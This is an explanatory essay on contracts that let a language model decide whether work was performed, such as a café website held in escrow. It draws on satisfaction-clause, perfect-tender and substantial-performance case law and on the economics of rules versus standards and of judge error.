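# Language Models as Judges of Contract Performance

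## What does a model decide when it judges contract performance?

Some contracts now leave it to an AI model to decide whether one side did the work it promised and should therefore be paid. The model receives the contract and the work, and returns a judgment on whether the work meets the contract. This is easy to accept when the promise was five files by Friday, but harder when the work had to be "conforming" or "aesthetically pleasing", because people honestly disagree about those words, especially when a fee depends on the answer. Older contracts left such judgments to people. A satisfaction clause, for instance, makes payment depend on the approval of the buyer or of a named third person. A model can do this job cheaply and quickly, but whether anyone should rely on it depends on what it has to work out.

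### Promises, conditions and breach

The textbook chapter *Introduction to Contract Law* briefly defines a contract as "a legally enforceable promise". Most commercial contracts contain at least two promises, one to do something and one to pay for it. Performance means doing what one promised. *Contracts § 669*, an entry in the American legal encyclopedia Am Jur 2d, defines breach as a failure to perform any part of the promise without a legal excuse.

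A condition is an event that has to happen before a duty falls due. If a buyer must pay "once the inspector approves", the buyer owes nothing and breaks no promise by withholding payment until then. A model's answer usually serves as a condition in a contract. The parties agree, in effect, that payment is due if the model answers yes. A designer who did everything right can therefore lose the fee if the model wrongly answers no, at least until someone with the power to correct the mistake does so.

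Suppose a café hires a freelance designer to build its website for $8,000. The café places the money in escrow, where a third party or a program holds it until a condition is met. The contract requires the site to "conform to the brief and be aesthetically pleasing". The brief lists five pages, the logo the café supplied and a layout that works on phones. The designer hands over the site, a model judges it, and the $8,000 goes either to the designer or back to the café.

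### From grading chatbots to releasing money

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Many current models also take in images, and some can open and navigate web pages. A language model judge is a language model instructed to grade a piece of work or rule on a question. Its verdict is its answer, along with any confidence figure it gives.

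The use of language models as judges comes from testing AI systems. Usually, one model scores another model's output against set criteria such as accuracy or tone, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* describes. Developers wanted this because their older automatic measures compared only wording or similarity in meaning and, as *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) explains, missed what people prefer in an answer.

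The café's judge does the same job as a model that grades chatbot answers, but it evaluates a website, with $8,000 at stake. A developer who grades ten thousand chatbot answers can tolerate a few hundred bad grades, provided they don't all err in the same direction. The café and the designer get only one verdict, so there are no others to offset a mistake.

### Three steps inside one verdict

Courts have long divided judgments such as "conforms" into separate steps. In *Not Shaken, Not Stirred* (2026), Jon Newman, a senior judge on a US federal appeals court, describes what a trial judge does when there is no jury: work out what happened, decide which law governs, and apply that law to the facts. In a jury trial, the jury finds the facts and the judge decides the law, but courts have disagreed over who should apply the law to the facts.

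A judge of contract performance must determine what a term requires, find out what the other party delivered, and decide whether the delivery meets the requirement. The judge can make a mistake in any one of these steps even after doing the other two correctly.

Suppose the café's judge takes "works on phones" to mean that the text fits a narrow screen, but the café and the designer both understood it to mean that customers could book tables from their phones. The judge inspects the site accurately and compares it correctly with the wrong requirement, so the café pays for a booking form that customers can't use on their phones.

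Or suppose the judge reads the term correctly but receives only screenshots. The screenshots show the booking form, but not that nothing happens when a customer presses the button. The judge would have rejected the site if it had received that information.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events and somebody must then declare the outcome, provide real cases in which the facts are hard to establish. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a market on how many times Donald Trump would say "steel mill" at a rally. The hard part is transcribing a video and counting the mentions. The question itself is fairly clear, though people might dispute whether a plural counts, and comparing two numbers is trivial. The paper also reports a test by the company Chainlink Labs in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 1,660 questions from the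 betting site Polymarket. It got 89.3% right overall and 99.7% right on sports, where there is an official result to look up.

A model can also fail at the decision step alone. *WebDevJudge* (2025), a test of model judges on web development, describes a case in which a page element met its requirement but was worded differently than expected. Human evaluators with explicit instructions accepted the element, but a language model and an AI agent (a model that can operate the page as a user would) both rejected it. A judge with this fault might fail the café's site because the designer had named the contact page "Find us".

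Keeping the steps separate helps when interpreting test results. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, a case that an earlier experiment had put to 61 American federal judges. A passenger was severely injured in a car accident, and the judges had to decide which of two states' laws governed her damages. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer, as the experiment defined it, in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and only older models without step-by-step reasoning scored slightly below the judges.

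That result is impressive, but it covers only two of the three steps. Every participant, human or machine, received written findings of fact from a fictional earlier judge, along with both sides' arguments and the full text of the legal sources. None of them had to establish facts such as where the crash happened. If the findings are wrong, even a judge that applies the law perfectly will apply it to the wrong facts.

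### Rules and standards

How much work each step involves depends on how the parties wrote the term. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards, and Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, bases the distinction on whether the term gets its content before or after people act. "Delivered by 1 May" is a rule because its content is set beforehand, while "aesthetically pleasing" is a standard. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate matter, so a forty-page technical specification may consist entirely of rules.

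With a rule, the parties did most of the interpreting when they drafted the contract, and the judge mainly has to find out what day the files arrived. With a standard such as "aesthetically pleasing", nobody settled beforehand what the term requires of a café website, so the judge has to settle it while deciding whether this site qualifies. Newman quotes the legal scholar Francis Bohlen, who wrote in 1924 that such terms are needed because nobody can anticipate every combination of circumstances, so a court can announce only broad principles and leave the jury to work out the standard for the case at hand.

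Posner and Saran's accident case had two versions. One used Wyoming's rule, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. The other used South Dakota's standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. GPT-5 made no errors under either, but this is weak evidence that standards are no harder for a model than rules. The experiment's designers arranged the facts so that the standard had one right answer, the state where both parties lived. Posner and Saran are not certain that South Dakota law compels that answer, and a human judge who chose otherwise may have been using the discretion that a standard allows. A standard such as "aesthetically pleasing" has no right answer built into it in this way.

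### Sorting the café's requirements

The café's clause mixes quite different kinds of terms. Even the simple ones have a part that a program can check and a part that a person or a model has to read.

| Requirement | A program can check | Needs reading | Needs taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pages | Five addresses load without errors | Does a page that holds only "coming soon" count? | |
| Supplied logo | The image file matches the café's | Is an all-white version still the supplied logo? | |
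| Layout works on phones | Nothing runs off a narrow screen; buttons respond | What must a customer be able to do on a phone? | |
| Conforms to the brief | | Must every item be exact, or is a small defect tolerable? | |
| Aesthetically pleasing | | Pleasing to whom: the owner, or the customers? | Does it please them? |

People who test websites for accessibility to disabled users make a similar distinction. The University of Wisconsin–Madison advises that automated tools do well on measurable conditions, such as whether the contrast between two colours meets a set minimum or whether a form field has a label, but that other barriers need human judgment.

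Researchers who train models to build websites split the work in much the same way. In *WebGen-R1* (2026), scripted checks press the buttons and submit the forms, and a vision model (one that takes images as input) scores how well the page matches the request and how good it looks. Visible signs of function, such as a form, can also affect the vision model's score, so a form that does nothing may still earn some credit.

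A web application's appearance is poor evidence of how well it works. *WebCraftBench* (2026) tested 17 models on 369 real-world requirements for web applications and scored the results separately for meeting the requirements, usability and aesthetics. Models that built better-looking applications also tended to build more usable ones, with a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Across individual applications, the correlation was only 0.36. The lower figure is more relevant to the café because it is buying one site. A judge that infers from an attractive home page that the booking form works will often be wrong.

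All of this assumes that the judge can inspect what the designer delivered. With a website it can, at least in principle, because the designer can hand over every file, and the judge can then load each page, read the code and try the form. But if the café also commissions a mural for its back wall, the judge sees only photographs of it. The painter, who wants the fee, most likely chose them, and they may leave out a corner where the paint is peeling.

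Newman lists the questions involved in deciding whether a defendant injured a plaintiff: who saw it, from how far away, in what light, and with what reason to slant the testimony. A judge who sees only photographs of a mural faces nearly the same questions, and skill at judging murals doesn't answer them. The same applies to a website when the judge gets a few screenshots instead of the site.

### Where people use or propose such judges

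Something close to the café's arrangement already exists as sample software. Arc, a blockchain from the payments company Circle, publishes a freelance escrow application in which the two sides agree on acceptance criteria, the client deposits digital dollars, and the freelancer uploads proof of the work. An OpenAI vision model checks the upload, and a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves assets when its coded conditions hold, then pays the freelancer or refunds the client. The model acts as the contract's oracle, its source of information about the outside world. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrow in jobs that AI agents carry out. After the work is submitted, only a single evaluator may approve or reject it. The draft doesn't mention language models, but the evaluator may be a program, so a model could supply its answer.

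The investment firm a16z crypto describes a proposal to let a model declare the outcomes of prediction markets, with the exact model and prompt fixed when each market is set up. Allen and colleagues imagine insurance contracts that pay out after a model has reviewed the claimant's account, the police report and the repair shop's inspection. AAA-ICDR (2025), the American Arbitration Association and its international division, already offers an AI arbitrator for small two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews each outcome before issuing the award.

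## How does contract law decide whether work is good enough?

Checking a model's verdict requires a standard for whether the work is good enough. Contract law has several, and they can lead to different verdicts on the same website.

Suppose the café's designer delivers on time. All five pages load, and customers can book tables from their phones. But the designer used an all-white version of the café's logo, and the pages are brown and mustard, which the owner calls hideous. The owner refuses to pay the $8,000.

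### The portrait and the buyer's honest opinion

The contract requires an "aesthetically pleasing" site but doesn't specify whom it has to please. Suppose for now that it requires the site to satisfy the owner, which makes it a satisfaction clause. Courts sometimes let the owner's honest opinion decide whether such a clause is met, however eccentric that opinion is, and sometimes ask whether a reasonable person in the owner's position would be satisfied.

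The best-known example of the first reading is Justice Marston's opinion in *Gibson v. Cranage*, a Michigan case from 1878. A seller persuaded a father to order an enlarged picture of his dead daughter, made from a small photograph. By the father's account, he didn't have to take it or pay for it unless it satisfied him "in every particular". He disliked the picture and rejected it, and the seller couldn't find out clearly what was wrong with it. The seller had the artist change it, but the father refused to look at it again until the trial, when he said it had the same faults.

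The father won. Marston accepted that the picture might have been excellent and that the father perhaps ought to have liked it, but the agreement gave him alone the right to decide. A portrait can impress artists and still displease the person who ordered it, who may be unable to explain why. The seller had agreed to these terms without fraud or mistake, so Marston saw no hardship in holding him to them.

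On this test, a café owner who truly hates the mustard pages owes nothing, even if every designer in town admires them. But the owner can't refuse for just any reason, as Justice Spence explained in *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958). A developer agreed to buy land next to a planned shopping centre for $57,500, provided that an estate agent first obtained leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". The landowner backed out, and the developer sued. The landowner argued that the contract had never been binding, because the developer could escape at will by calling the leases unsatisfactory. The trial court agreed with her.

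California's Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that the developer's duty to judge the leases honestly was enough of a commitment to make the contract binding. Spence, quoting an earlier legal treatise, wrote that a buyer must be dissatisfied with the performance itself, because a buyer who complains may simply no longer want the contract. If the café's owner likes the site well enough but rejects it after finding somebody who would build one for $3,000, the refusal is dishonest and the café still owes the fee.

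Spence also described how courts choose between the two readings. If the clause concerns commercial quality, operative fitness or mechanical utility, they ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If it concerns "fancy, taste, or judgment", they ask whether the buyer is honestly dissatisfied. Spence put shopping-centre leases in the second group, though they are hardly a matter of taste, because assessing them means weighing many factors, such as the rents, the length of each lease, and the tenants' finances and type of business. So a court may leave a decision to the buyer simply because it is complicated. That reason would lose some of its force if an outsider could weigh all those factors reliably.

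### The factory wall and the reasonable buyer

American courts mostly favour the reasonable-person reading where they can use it. Under section 228 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential but non-binding summary of American contract law, courts should prefer that reading whenever it is "practicable" to determine whether a reasonable person would be satisfied.

Judge Posner (1983) applied this in *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc.* to a dispute that at first looks like one about taste. (He is not the Posner who co-authored the experiment with GPT-5 and the car accident.) General Motors hired Baystone to extend a Chevrolet plant in Indiana, and Baystone hired Morin to put up aluminium walls. The siding had to match the finish of the existing walls, and General Motors' agent had the final decision on "artistic effect". In bright sunlight, from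 a sharp angle, Morin's siding looked uneven. General Motors' representative rejected it, Baystone paid another firm to replace it, and Morin sued for the remaining $23,000 of the contract price. The trial judge told the jury to ask whether a reasonable owner should have been satisfied. Morin won, and the federal appeals court upheld the judgment.

Posner treated the reasonableness test as an estimate of what the parties would have agreed to if they had foreseen the dispute. No supplier of pig iron would have let its payment depend on whether a steel-plant manager liked the shape of the pieces. Someone who commissions a portrait, by contrast, wants a picture that pleases them, whatever connoisseurs might think. Posner found the siding more like the pig iron, because the building was a factory and the contract specified unpainted mill-finish aluminium, which usually looks uneven. General Motors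 could have ordered painted siding if it cared about a uniform finish. Morin would also have charged more to accept the risk of rejection under a standard it might not be able to meet.

The words "artistic effect" were the main difficulty for this argument. Posner pointed out that they came from item 17 of a general-purpose form, with a qualification attached, and doubted that anyone had meant them to cover a factory wall. He acknowledged that much of this was conjecture, and he deferred in part to the trial judge, an experienced Indiana lawyer. He added that if the parties had meant to let General Motors' representative reject work based on private taste, even an unreasonable rejection would have been proper. Some courts apply the honesty test even to ordinary commercial work.

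The café's website falls between the portrait and the wall. Its booking form is plainly a matter of operative fitness. Its colours are harder to classify, because a café partly sells atmosphere, and the owner may care about that as much as the father cared about the portrait. But the site exists to bring in customers, and people who know the trade can judge whether it looks good enough for that. If the contract required only that the site be "aesthetically pleasing", a court would probably ask whether a reasonable café owner would be satisfied, and the designer would have a good chance of being paid despite the mustard. If the contract required it to be "pleasing to the owner, in the owner's sole judgment", the designer would probably lose, unless the owner was lying about disliking it.

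### Does any defect count?

Whether the site "conforms to the brief" doesn't depend on anyone's satisfaction. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly all American states have adopted, governs sales of goods. In the New York State Senate's text of *Section 2-106* (2026), goods or conduct conform when they are in accordance with the obligations under the contract. This definition doesn't settle how much a small departure matters.

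The starting point for goods is the strict "perfect tender rule". Section 2-601 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-601* reproduces, lets a buyer reject the whole delivery if the goods "fail in any respect to conform to the contract". The buyer may instead accept everything, or accept some commercial units and reject the rest. If the café's website counted as goods and "supplied logo" meant the exact file, the white logo alone would justify rejecting the website.

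The seller often gets a second chance, known as cure. Under New Mexico Statutes' *Section 55-2-508* (2018), a seller may notify the buyer before the deadline and deliver again, correctly. Even after the deadline, a seller who had reasonable grounds to think the first delivery would be acceptable gets a further reasonable time. The official comments describe this as protection against a "surprise rejection". Those grounds may come from the parties' earlier dealings or from the customs of the trade, but a seller of precision parts should know that the buyer needs an exact match. A designer whose last three clients accepted white logos could plausibly claim the extra time. Swapping the file takes minutes, so the correct outcome under these rules is probably to let the designer deliver a new file rather than to order a refund.

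Article 35 of the United Nations convention on international sales of goods (reproduced in CISG-online's *Art. 35 CISG*) adds requirements that the parties may never have written down. The goods must match the contract in quantity, quality and description. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the goods must also have the qualities of any sample or model the seller showed the buyer, and suit any particular purpose the buyer expressly or implicitly made known to the seller. The particular-purpose requirement doesn't apply if the buyer didn't rely on the seller's skill or had no good reason to. Saidov (2013), in *Article 35 of the CISG*, calls fitness for ordinary purposes the "ultimate fall-back rule" and gives a known particular purpose priority over it.

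If these tests applied to the café, the judge would need more than the brief. Suppose the designer had won the job with a mock-up in the café's usual blue. The mustard pages might then fail because they don't match the mock-up, and the judge wouldn't have to decide whether mustard looks good. If the owner had told the designer that the site was mainly for taking bookings, a site without a booking form could fail even if the brief never mentioned one.

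However, a custom website may not count as goods at all. In *Conwell v. Gray Loon Outdoor Marketing Group, Inc.*, Chief Justice Shepard (2009) considered a job very like the café's, in which a business hired a marketing firm to build its website for an estimated $8,080. The dispute was over a later bill for changes, so the case didn't test the quality of the work. But Indiana's Supreme Court held that the Uniform Commercial Code didn't govern the deal, which was mainly for services because the firm was designing a site for one customer and hosting it on its own server. The café's deal differs in that its designer only hands over files, and Shepard warned against assuming that all custom software is a service. Still, the café's contract probably falls under ordinary judge-made contract law, which excuses small defects more readily than the perfect tender rule does.

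### The wrong pipe

The leading case on small defects is Judge Cardozo's opinion in *Jacob & Youngs, Inc. v Kent* (1921). A builder put up a country house in New York for more than $77,000. The contract required pipe made in Reading, but some of it came from other factories because of a subcontractor's oversight. By the time the owner found out, most of the pipe was inside finished walls, and replacing it would have meant demolishing large parts of the house. The owner's architect refused to issue the certificate for final payment, and the builder sued for the last $3,483.46.

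The builder won by four votes to three. Cardozo reasoned that an "omission, both trivial and innocent" need not cost a builder the whole unpaid balance. The owner may normally deduct the cost of fixing the defect. If that cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit, the owner may deduct only the loss in value, which was little or nothing here because the pipe was of the same quality. Under this doctrine, called substantial performance, a judge has to weigh the purpose of the requirement, the desire behind it, the excuse for the departure and how cruel it would be to enforce the contract to the letter. The doctrine does not protect a builder who departs from the contract on purpose.

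Judge McLaughlin, dissenting, thought the owner had a right to Reading pipe even if wanting it was "a mere whim". He also doubted that the mistake was so innocent, since no one had checked the pipe after the first delivery and only about two-fifths of the total appeared to be the right brand. The majority's approach has still lasted. Goldberg (2015) argues in *Rethinking Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* that standard building contracts now incorporate essentially the same result.

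For the café, substantial performance might mean paying $7,900 and keeping $100 to replace the logo, which a yes-or-no verdict can't express. The judge would also need to know why the logo was white. If the designer picked the wrong file by accident, the deduction is the obvious answer, but a designer who disliked the café's colours and overrode the brief has a much weaker case. Cardozo also noted that substitutes may matter more in art than in things of mere utility, and a logo is closer to art than a pipe is.

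The escrow could take this protection away. Cardozo's contract didn't clearly make the brand of pipe a condition of payment, and he said that parties who want every detail to be a condition are free to say so. A contract that releases the café's money only if the site matches every item in the brief arguably does that. Even then, section 229 of the Restatement lets a court excuse a condition that would cause a disproportionate loss, unless the condition was a material part of the bargain. Open Casebook's *Breach*, a teaching collection, reprints an illustration based on the pipe case in which the contract expressly makes each payment conditional on the right brand. A court may still award the builder the unpaid $10,000, less any damages for using the wrong pipe. But a court would grant that relief after the money had already gone back to the café.

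### Naming someone else to decide

Building contracts have long made payment depend on a certificate from an architect or engineer. That person, rather than the buyer or a court, then decides whether the work is good enough. The preference for a reasonable-person test in section 228 of the Restatement doesn't apply, because that section covers clauses requiring the buyer's satisfaction. Section 227 deals with named third persons, and Open Casebook includes its illustrations.

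In the starting example, a builder does a $20,000 repair job, payable once the owner's architect is satisfied and issues a certificate. The architect refuses and explains why. Other experts think the work is fine and reject the explanation. The builder still gets nothing because the architect's dissatisfaction is honest, even though it is unreasonable.

The result changes if the architect admits to being satisfied but withholds the certificate anyway. The certificate is then only evidence, and the owner must pay. A court will also order payment if the architect never inspects the work properly and gives no reasons, or makes a gross mistake about the facts, provided the architect ought reasonably to have been satisfied. It does so because the parties assumed they would get an honest judgment free of such mistakes. In another illustration, the architect colludes with the owner, and the builder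 can recover without the certificate.

Expert determination applies the same practice outside construction. The parties name an expert, such as an accountant to value a company's shares or an engineer to test a machine, and agree to accept the answer. Unlike an arbitrator, the expert can usually rely on personal knowledge and inspection without hearing argument from both sides. English courts generally hold the parties to an honest answer even if it is wrong. They will set an answer aside for fraud or collusion, or if the expert departed materially from the instructions, for example by valuing the wrong company.

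Suppose the café and the designer had named a retired web designer to decide whether the site was good enough. If she opened every page, tried the booking form and rejected the site because she found the colours drab, her decision would probably stand, even if most designers disagreed. If she looked only at the home page and gave no reasons, or rejected the site for lacking a booking form that it actually had, a court could decide the question itself. Whether courts would treat a model's verdict the same way is unsettled.

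### What to ask the model

If a model takes the retired designer's place, somebody has to tell it which test to apply. The tests involve different questions and require different evidence.

| Test | Question for the model | Evidence beyond the site and the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Honest satisfaction | Does this owner really dislike the site? | The owner's messages and behaviour |
| Reasonable satisfaction | Would a reasonable café owner be satisfied? | The price, the site's purpose, what the trade usually delivers |
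| Perfect tender | Does the site depart from the contract at all? | Mock-ups, agreed changes, time left for repairs |
| Substantial performance | Is the departure minor and innocent, and how much should the café deduct? | How the mistake happened, the cost of fixing it |

For the honesty test, a model would learn very little from the website itself about whether the owner is sincerely dissatisfied. It would learn more from whether the owner complained before or after getting a cheaper quote, and whether the café has quietly started using the site. It would also have to avoid treating a vague complaint as a sign of bad faith, since the father in the portrait case won without ever giving the seller a clear reason.

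Juries face the same problem, and the trial judge tells them which test to apply. The only issue on appeal in the factory case was whether the judge had given the jury the right test. Posner wrote that the judgment for Morin was correct if the instruction about a reasonable owner was correct, and that otherwise there had to be a new trial on whether General Motors' representative was really dissatisfied. A model told only to decide whether the café's site is "aesthetically pleasing" has to pick a test itself, and its answer may not identify which one it used.

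## Why do parties write vague standards, and does a cheap judge change that?

Economists who study contracts think vague terms are often a sensible way to save money, because precise terms are expensive to write and the parties may never need them. Large companies with good lawyers sign contracts that call for "best efforts" or "commercially reasonable" conduct, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation. The café could have avoided much of its trouble with a few extra pages specifying the colours, the logo file and what customers had to be able to do on their phones. Nobody would then need to decide what "aesthetically pleasing" means. A model that gives a verdict for $50 changes how much parties save by leaving such terms vague.

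### Paying for precision now or later

Kaplow analysed the choice between rules and standards for laws, but most of the reasoning also applies to contracts. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because people have to guess what a standard will require of them, or pay a lawyer to guess, and a judge then has to spend time deciding what it required.

The better choice therefore depends on how often the same question comes up. If thousands of firms dispose of the same hazardous cleaning fluid every week, a regulator should study the fluid once and publish the answer. If a chemical is thrown out only once in a decade, the study would probably be wasted, and a court can look into it if somebody gets hurt.

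The café's website is like the rare chemical, because the café may buy only one site in five years and its specification would be little use to the bakery next door. An agency that builds 300 café websites a year is closer to the regulator's position. If it spends $20,000 on a detailed standard contract, it can recover the cost within a year at about $67 a site.

In Kaplow's account, rules also influence what people do more than standards, because people can easily find out what a rule requires. A standard guides only those who correctly predict how a judge will apply it. If the contract had required the café's usual blue, the designer would have used it instead of having to guess and choosing mustard.

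Many people prefer standards because rules seem crude. Kaplow thinks this objection often confuses how detailed a term is with whether its content is set in advance. "No more than three colours" would fail some lovely websites and pass some ugly ones, but that rule is crude because it is short, and a drafter could write a longer one with exceptions. A judge can also apply a standard crudely. If a model decides whether a site is "aesthetically pleasing" by counting its colours, the term is still a standard in Kaplow's sense, because nobody told the designer beforehand that it would count colours. The parties then have the unpredictability of a standard and the crudeness of a short rule.

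### What the parties know and what they can prove

Scott and Triantis apply similar reasoning to contracts in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006). They call negotiation and drafting the "front end" and litigation the "back end". A vague term lowers front-end costs and raises back-end costs, but the parties pay the back-end costs only if they have a dispute.

The parties also get something for that money, because a court has to consider only how this website went wrong, whereas whoever drafts a specification has to imagine all the ways a website could. Scott and Triantis point out that courts usually have to rely on proxies for what the parties care about. The café cares whether the site will attract customers, but the evidence will be about loading times, bookings or an expert's opinion. A vague contract postpones the choice of proxies until people know more, whereas the parties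 to a precise contract choose them in advance and may choose badly. For example, a designer could meet a two-second loading limit with a hideous page.

Economists also call a fact observable if both parties know it, and verifiable if they can prove it to a court. The owner and the designer may both know that the designer threw together the last two pages in an evening, but a court would hear only two people contradicting each other. In the simplest economic models, parties don't write terms that depend on unverifiable facts because nobody could enforce those terms.

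Scott and Triantis treat verifiability as a matter of cost instead. A party can prove most things to some degree of confidence if it spends enough. But hardly anyone would spend $6,000 to prove that a page looks rushed on an $8,000 job, so the quality of small jobs depends on reputation, deposits and the hope of repeat business. A $50 verdict could make promises about quality worth enforcing on these jobs. This may matter more than any money saved on disputes that people already bring.

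A cheap judge would help only with facts the model can access. The website's files may show that two pages are poor, but they won't show how the designer spent the evening. If the contract required "reasonable effort", the model would have to guess the effort from the result, and a talented designer can produce a decent page without much effort.

### What a $50 verdict does to the café's contract

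Suppose a detailed specification would cost the café and the designer $900 to draft, and a vague contract $100. They expect a dispute over one delivery in five. A human arbitrator would charge $2,000 to check the site against the specification, but $6,000 to hear evidence about whether the site is aesthetically pleasing. Each contract's expected cost is its drafting cost plus the chance of a dispute times the cost of deciding it.

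| Who decides, and how often | Detailed specification | Vague standard |
|---|---|---|
| Human arbitrator, one delivery in five | $900 + $400 = $1,300 | $100 + $1,200 = $1,300 |
| $50 model, one delivery in five | $900 + $10 = $910 | $100 + $10 = $110 |
| $50 model, every delivery | $900 + $50 = $950 | $100 + $50 = $150 |

The parties have no reason to prefer either contract if the arbitrator judges performance, but the vague one is $800 cheaper if the model does. Rules are easier to check, but that saves little when judging costs almost nothing under either kind of term. Drafting is then nearly the only cost left, and vague terms are cheaper to draft.

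The figures are invented, and they omit the cost of guessing what a standard requires, which Kaplow emphasises. If the designer spends an extra $1,000 of working time on alternative layouts because nobody can say what the café wants, the specification becomes the cheaper option.

They also leave out wrong verdicts. Suppose each one costs $8,000, the whole fee. If one delivery in five goes to the model, every extra percentage point of error under the vague term costs $16 on average (0.2 × 0.01 × $8,000). The $800 saving would disappear only if the model's error rate were 50 percentage points higher under the vague term than under the specification. By this estimate, vague drafting would be worthwhile even with a rather bad judge.

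That conclusion depends on disputes staying rare. One in five was a plausible guess for the dispute rate when a dispute cost thousands of dollars. If the café can pay $50 for a chance of getting $8,000 back, it may dispute every delivery. Some escrow programs also send every delivery to the model automatically. When the model judges every delivery, each extra percentage point of error costs $80, and ten points use up the saving.

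The threshold can be lower still if vague terms attract more disputes than precise ones. Suppose one delivery in five is disputed under the specification, and the model errs in 5% of those disputes. The specification then costs $910 plus $80 for mistakes, or $990 in total. If the café disputes every delivery under the vague contract, that contract costs $150 plus the cost of mistakes, which comes to $990 when the model errs in 10.5% of disputes. A gap of 5.5 percentage points between the error rates is then enough to make the specification worthwhile.

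On the other hand, $8,000 may overstate the harm of a wrong verdict, because the café gains whatever fee the designer loses, and vice versa. If, before signing, both parties would put the harm at $2,000, the threshold with every delivery judged rises from 10 points to 40. But the $2,000 figure is right only if mistakes don't change how anyone behaves, and they probably do.

### How mistakes change the work

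Hadfield (1994) argued in *Judicial Competence and the Interpretation of Incomplete Contracts* that the best way to interpret an incomplete contract depends on how competent the court is. An ambitious approach ideal for a court that never errs can do harm when used by a court that makes mistakes, partly because people anticipate those mistakes when they decide how to perform.

Suppose careful work takes the designer an extra $1,500 of time and a model judges every delivery. A perfect judge awards $8,000 for a good site and nothing for a bad one, so care is well worth the extra time. If the judge gets 10% of good sites and 10% of bad sites wrong, a good site earns $7,200 on average and a bad one $800, so care still adds $6,400. If the judge gets 45% wrong in each direction, the averages are $4,400 and $3,600. Care then adds only $800, which is less than the $1,500 of time it takes, so a designer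 who thought only about money would skimp.

A judge with a good overall score can have the same effect. If nine sites in ten are good, and the model approves 99% of the good sites and 95% of the bad ones, it is right about 90% of the time. But a good site earns the designer $7,920 on average and a bad one $7,600, so care adds just $320. The café would be paying for a verdict that is almost always approval. The designer's incentives depend on the difference between the two approval rates, which an overall accuracy figure can hide.

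Parties who expect such mistakes can still use the cheap judge for some terms. If a model reliably detects broken booking forms but is close to guessing about colour, they could make payment depend on the form and rely on the designer's wish to be hired again to get the colours right. The café would lose little by dropping colour from the payment conditions, because near-random verdicts would not have protected it much.

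### Could machines turn standards into instructions?

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2017) predicted a more radical change. Lawmakers would set broad goals, much like standards, and leave machines to translate them into "microdirectives", which are precise, rule-like instructions for a particular person in a particular situation. Drivers would get speed limits calculated for their own experience, the weather and the time of day, instead of a general duty to drive safely or one limit for everybody.

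Casey and Niblett made a parallel argument about private agreements in *Self-Driving Contracts* (2017). The parties would agree on an objective, and an algorithm would fill in the specific terms as circumstances changed. An ordinary smart contract, by contrast, only carries out terms the parties have already settled. In the café's case, a self-driving contract would give the designer specific instructions during the job, such as to enlarge the booking button or change the mustard to blue.

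An obvious objection in 2017 was the lack of data. A system might learn to predict how a tax authority will classify a worker, because there are many past decisions to learn from, but nobody has a large collection of rulings on whether café websites are beautiful. Language models weaken this objection because they can give detailed advice on a site without such a collection, though without past rulings it is still hard to tell whether the advice is right.

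The problem with the objective is more persistent. An algorithm can't turn "aesthetically pleasing" into instructions until somebody decides whom the site should please. The parties' interests also diverge once they have signed, because the owner would like more work for the same $8,000 and the designer would like to do less. Casey and Niblett could reply that the parties should agree on a measurable goal at the outset, such as more bookings, and let the algorithm derive the instructions from it. That would suit some contracts, but bookings also depend on the food, the weather and the café across the street, so few designers would agree to a fee that depended on them.

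Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, criticizes the broader idea that legal work is an algorithm that turns facts into legal results. He accepts that automation may make legal work more efficient where both the law and the facts are clear, but worries that in other cases it will displace improvisation and deliberation. A contract term like "aesthetically pleasing" is far from clear in either respect.

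The microdirectives that Casey and Niblett predict would reach people before they act, but the café's model gives its verdict after the designer has finished. So although the model makes the standard cheaper to apply, it doesn't turn the standard into a rule.

It could come close, though, if the designer had access to the same model with the same instructions. Ten trial verdicts on drafts would cost $500, which is less than the $800 saved by not writing a specification. The designer might learn in the first week that the model tends to rule against mustard. This works only if the model gives the same verdict when it judges the same draft again at the end, and the designer may end up building a site to win the model's approval rather than to suit the café's customers. Still, this is an advantage over the usual way of applying a standard, because a designer can't hire a future jury to comment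 on drafts.

### The temptation to simplify the standard

Casey and Niblett hoped that machines would make the law more finely tailored. Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, feared that people would first change the law to suit the machines. Lawyers commonly think standards are hard to automate because standards don't describe steps a program can follow. Sheppard thinks this view underestimates how much freedom a vague standard gives its interpreters. Some readings are much more rule-like than others, and people who want automation will be drawn to those.

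Sheppard's main example is the "reasonably prudent person", the test that American courts use to decide whether somebody was negligent. On one reading, a reasonable person does what the average person does, which a computer could estimate from enough data. Another reading, named after Judge Learned Hand, requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. Other readings appeal to social conventions or morality and are much harder to program. He expected promoters of automation to favour fringe readings such as average conduct because they are cheaper to build.

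He imagines a society that settles every legal dispute by spinning a wheel of fortune, to show how much depends on what people will accept. Such a society could automate its courts today at very little cost. Nobody would accept that, but people might accept a smaller reduction in quality if it made automation possible sooner.

A developer who followed Sheppard's script could judge the café's site by its distance from the average café site. A brown and mustard site might fail only because other cafés use blue and white. A dull copy of those cafés' sites would pass, even if the owner had hired a designer to avoid looking like them.

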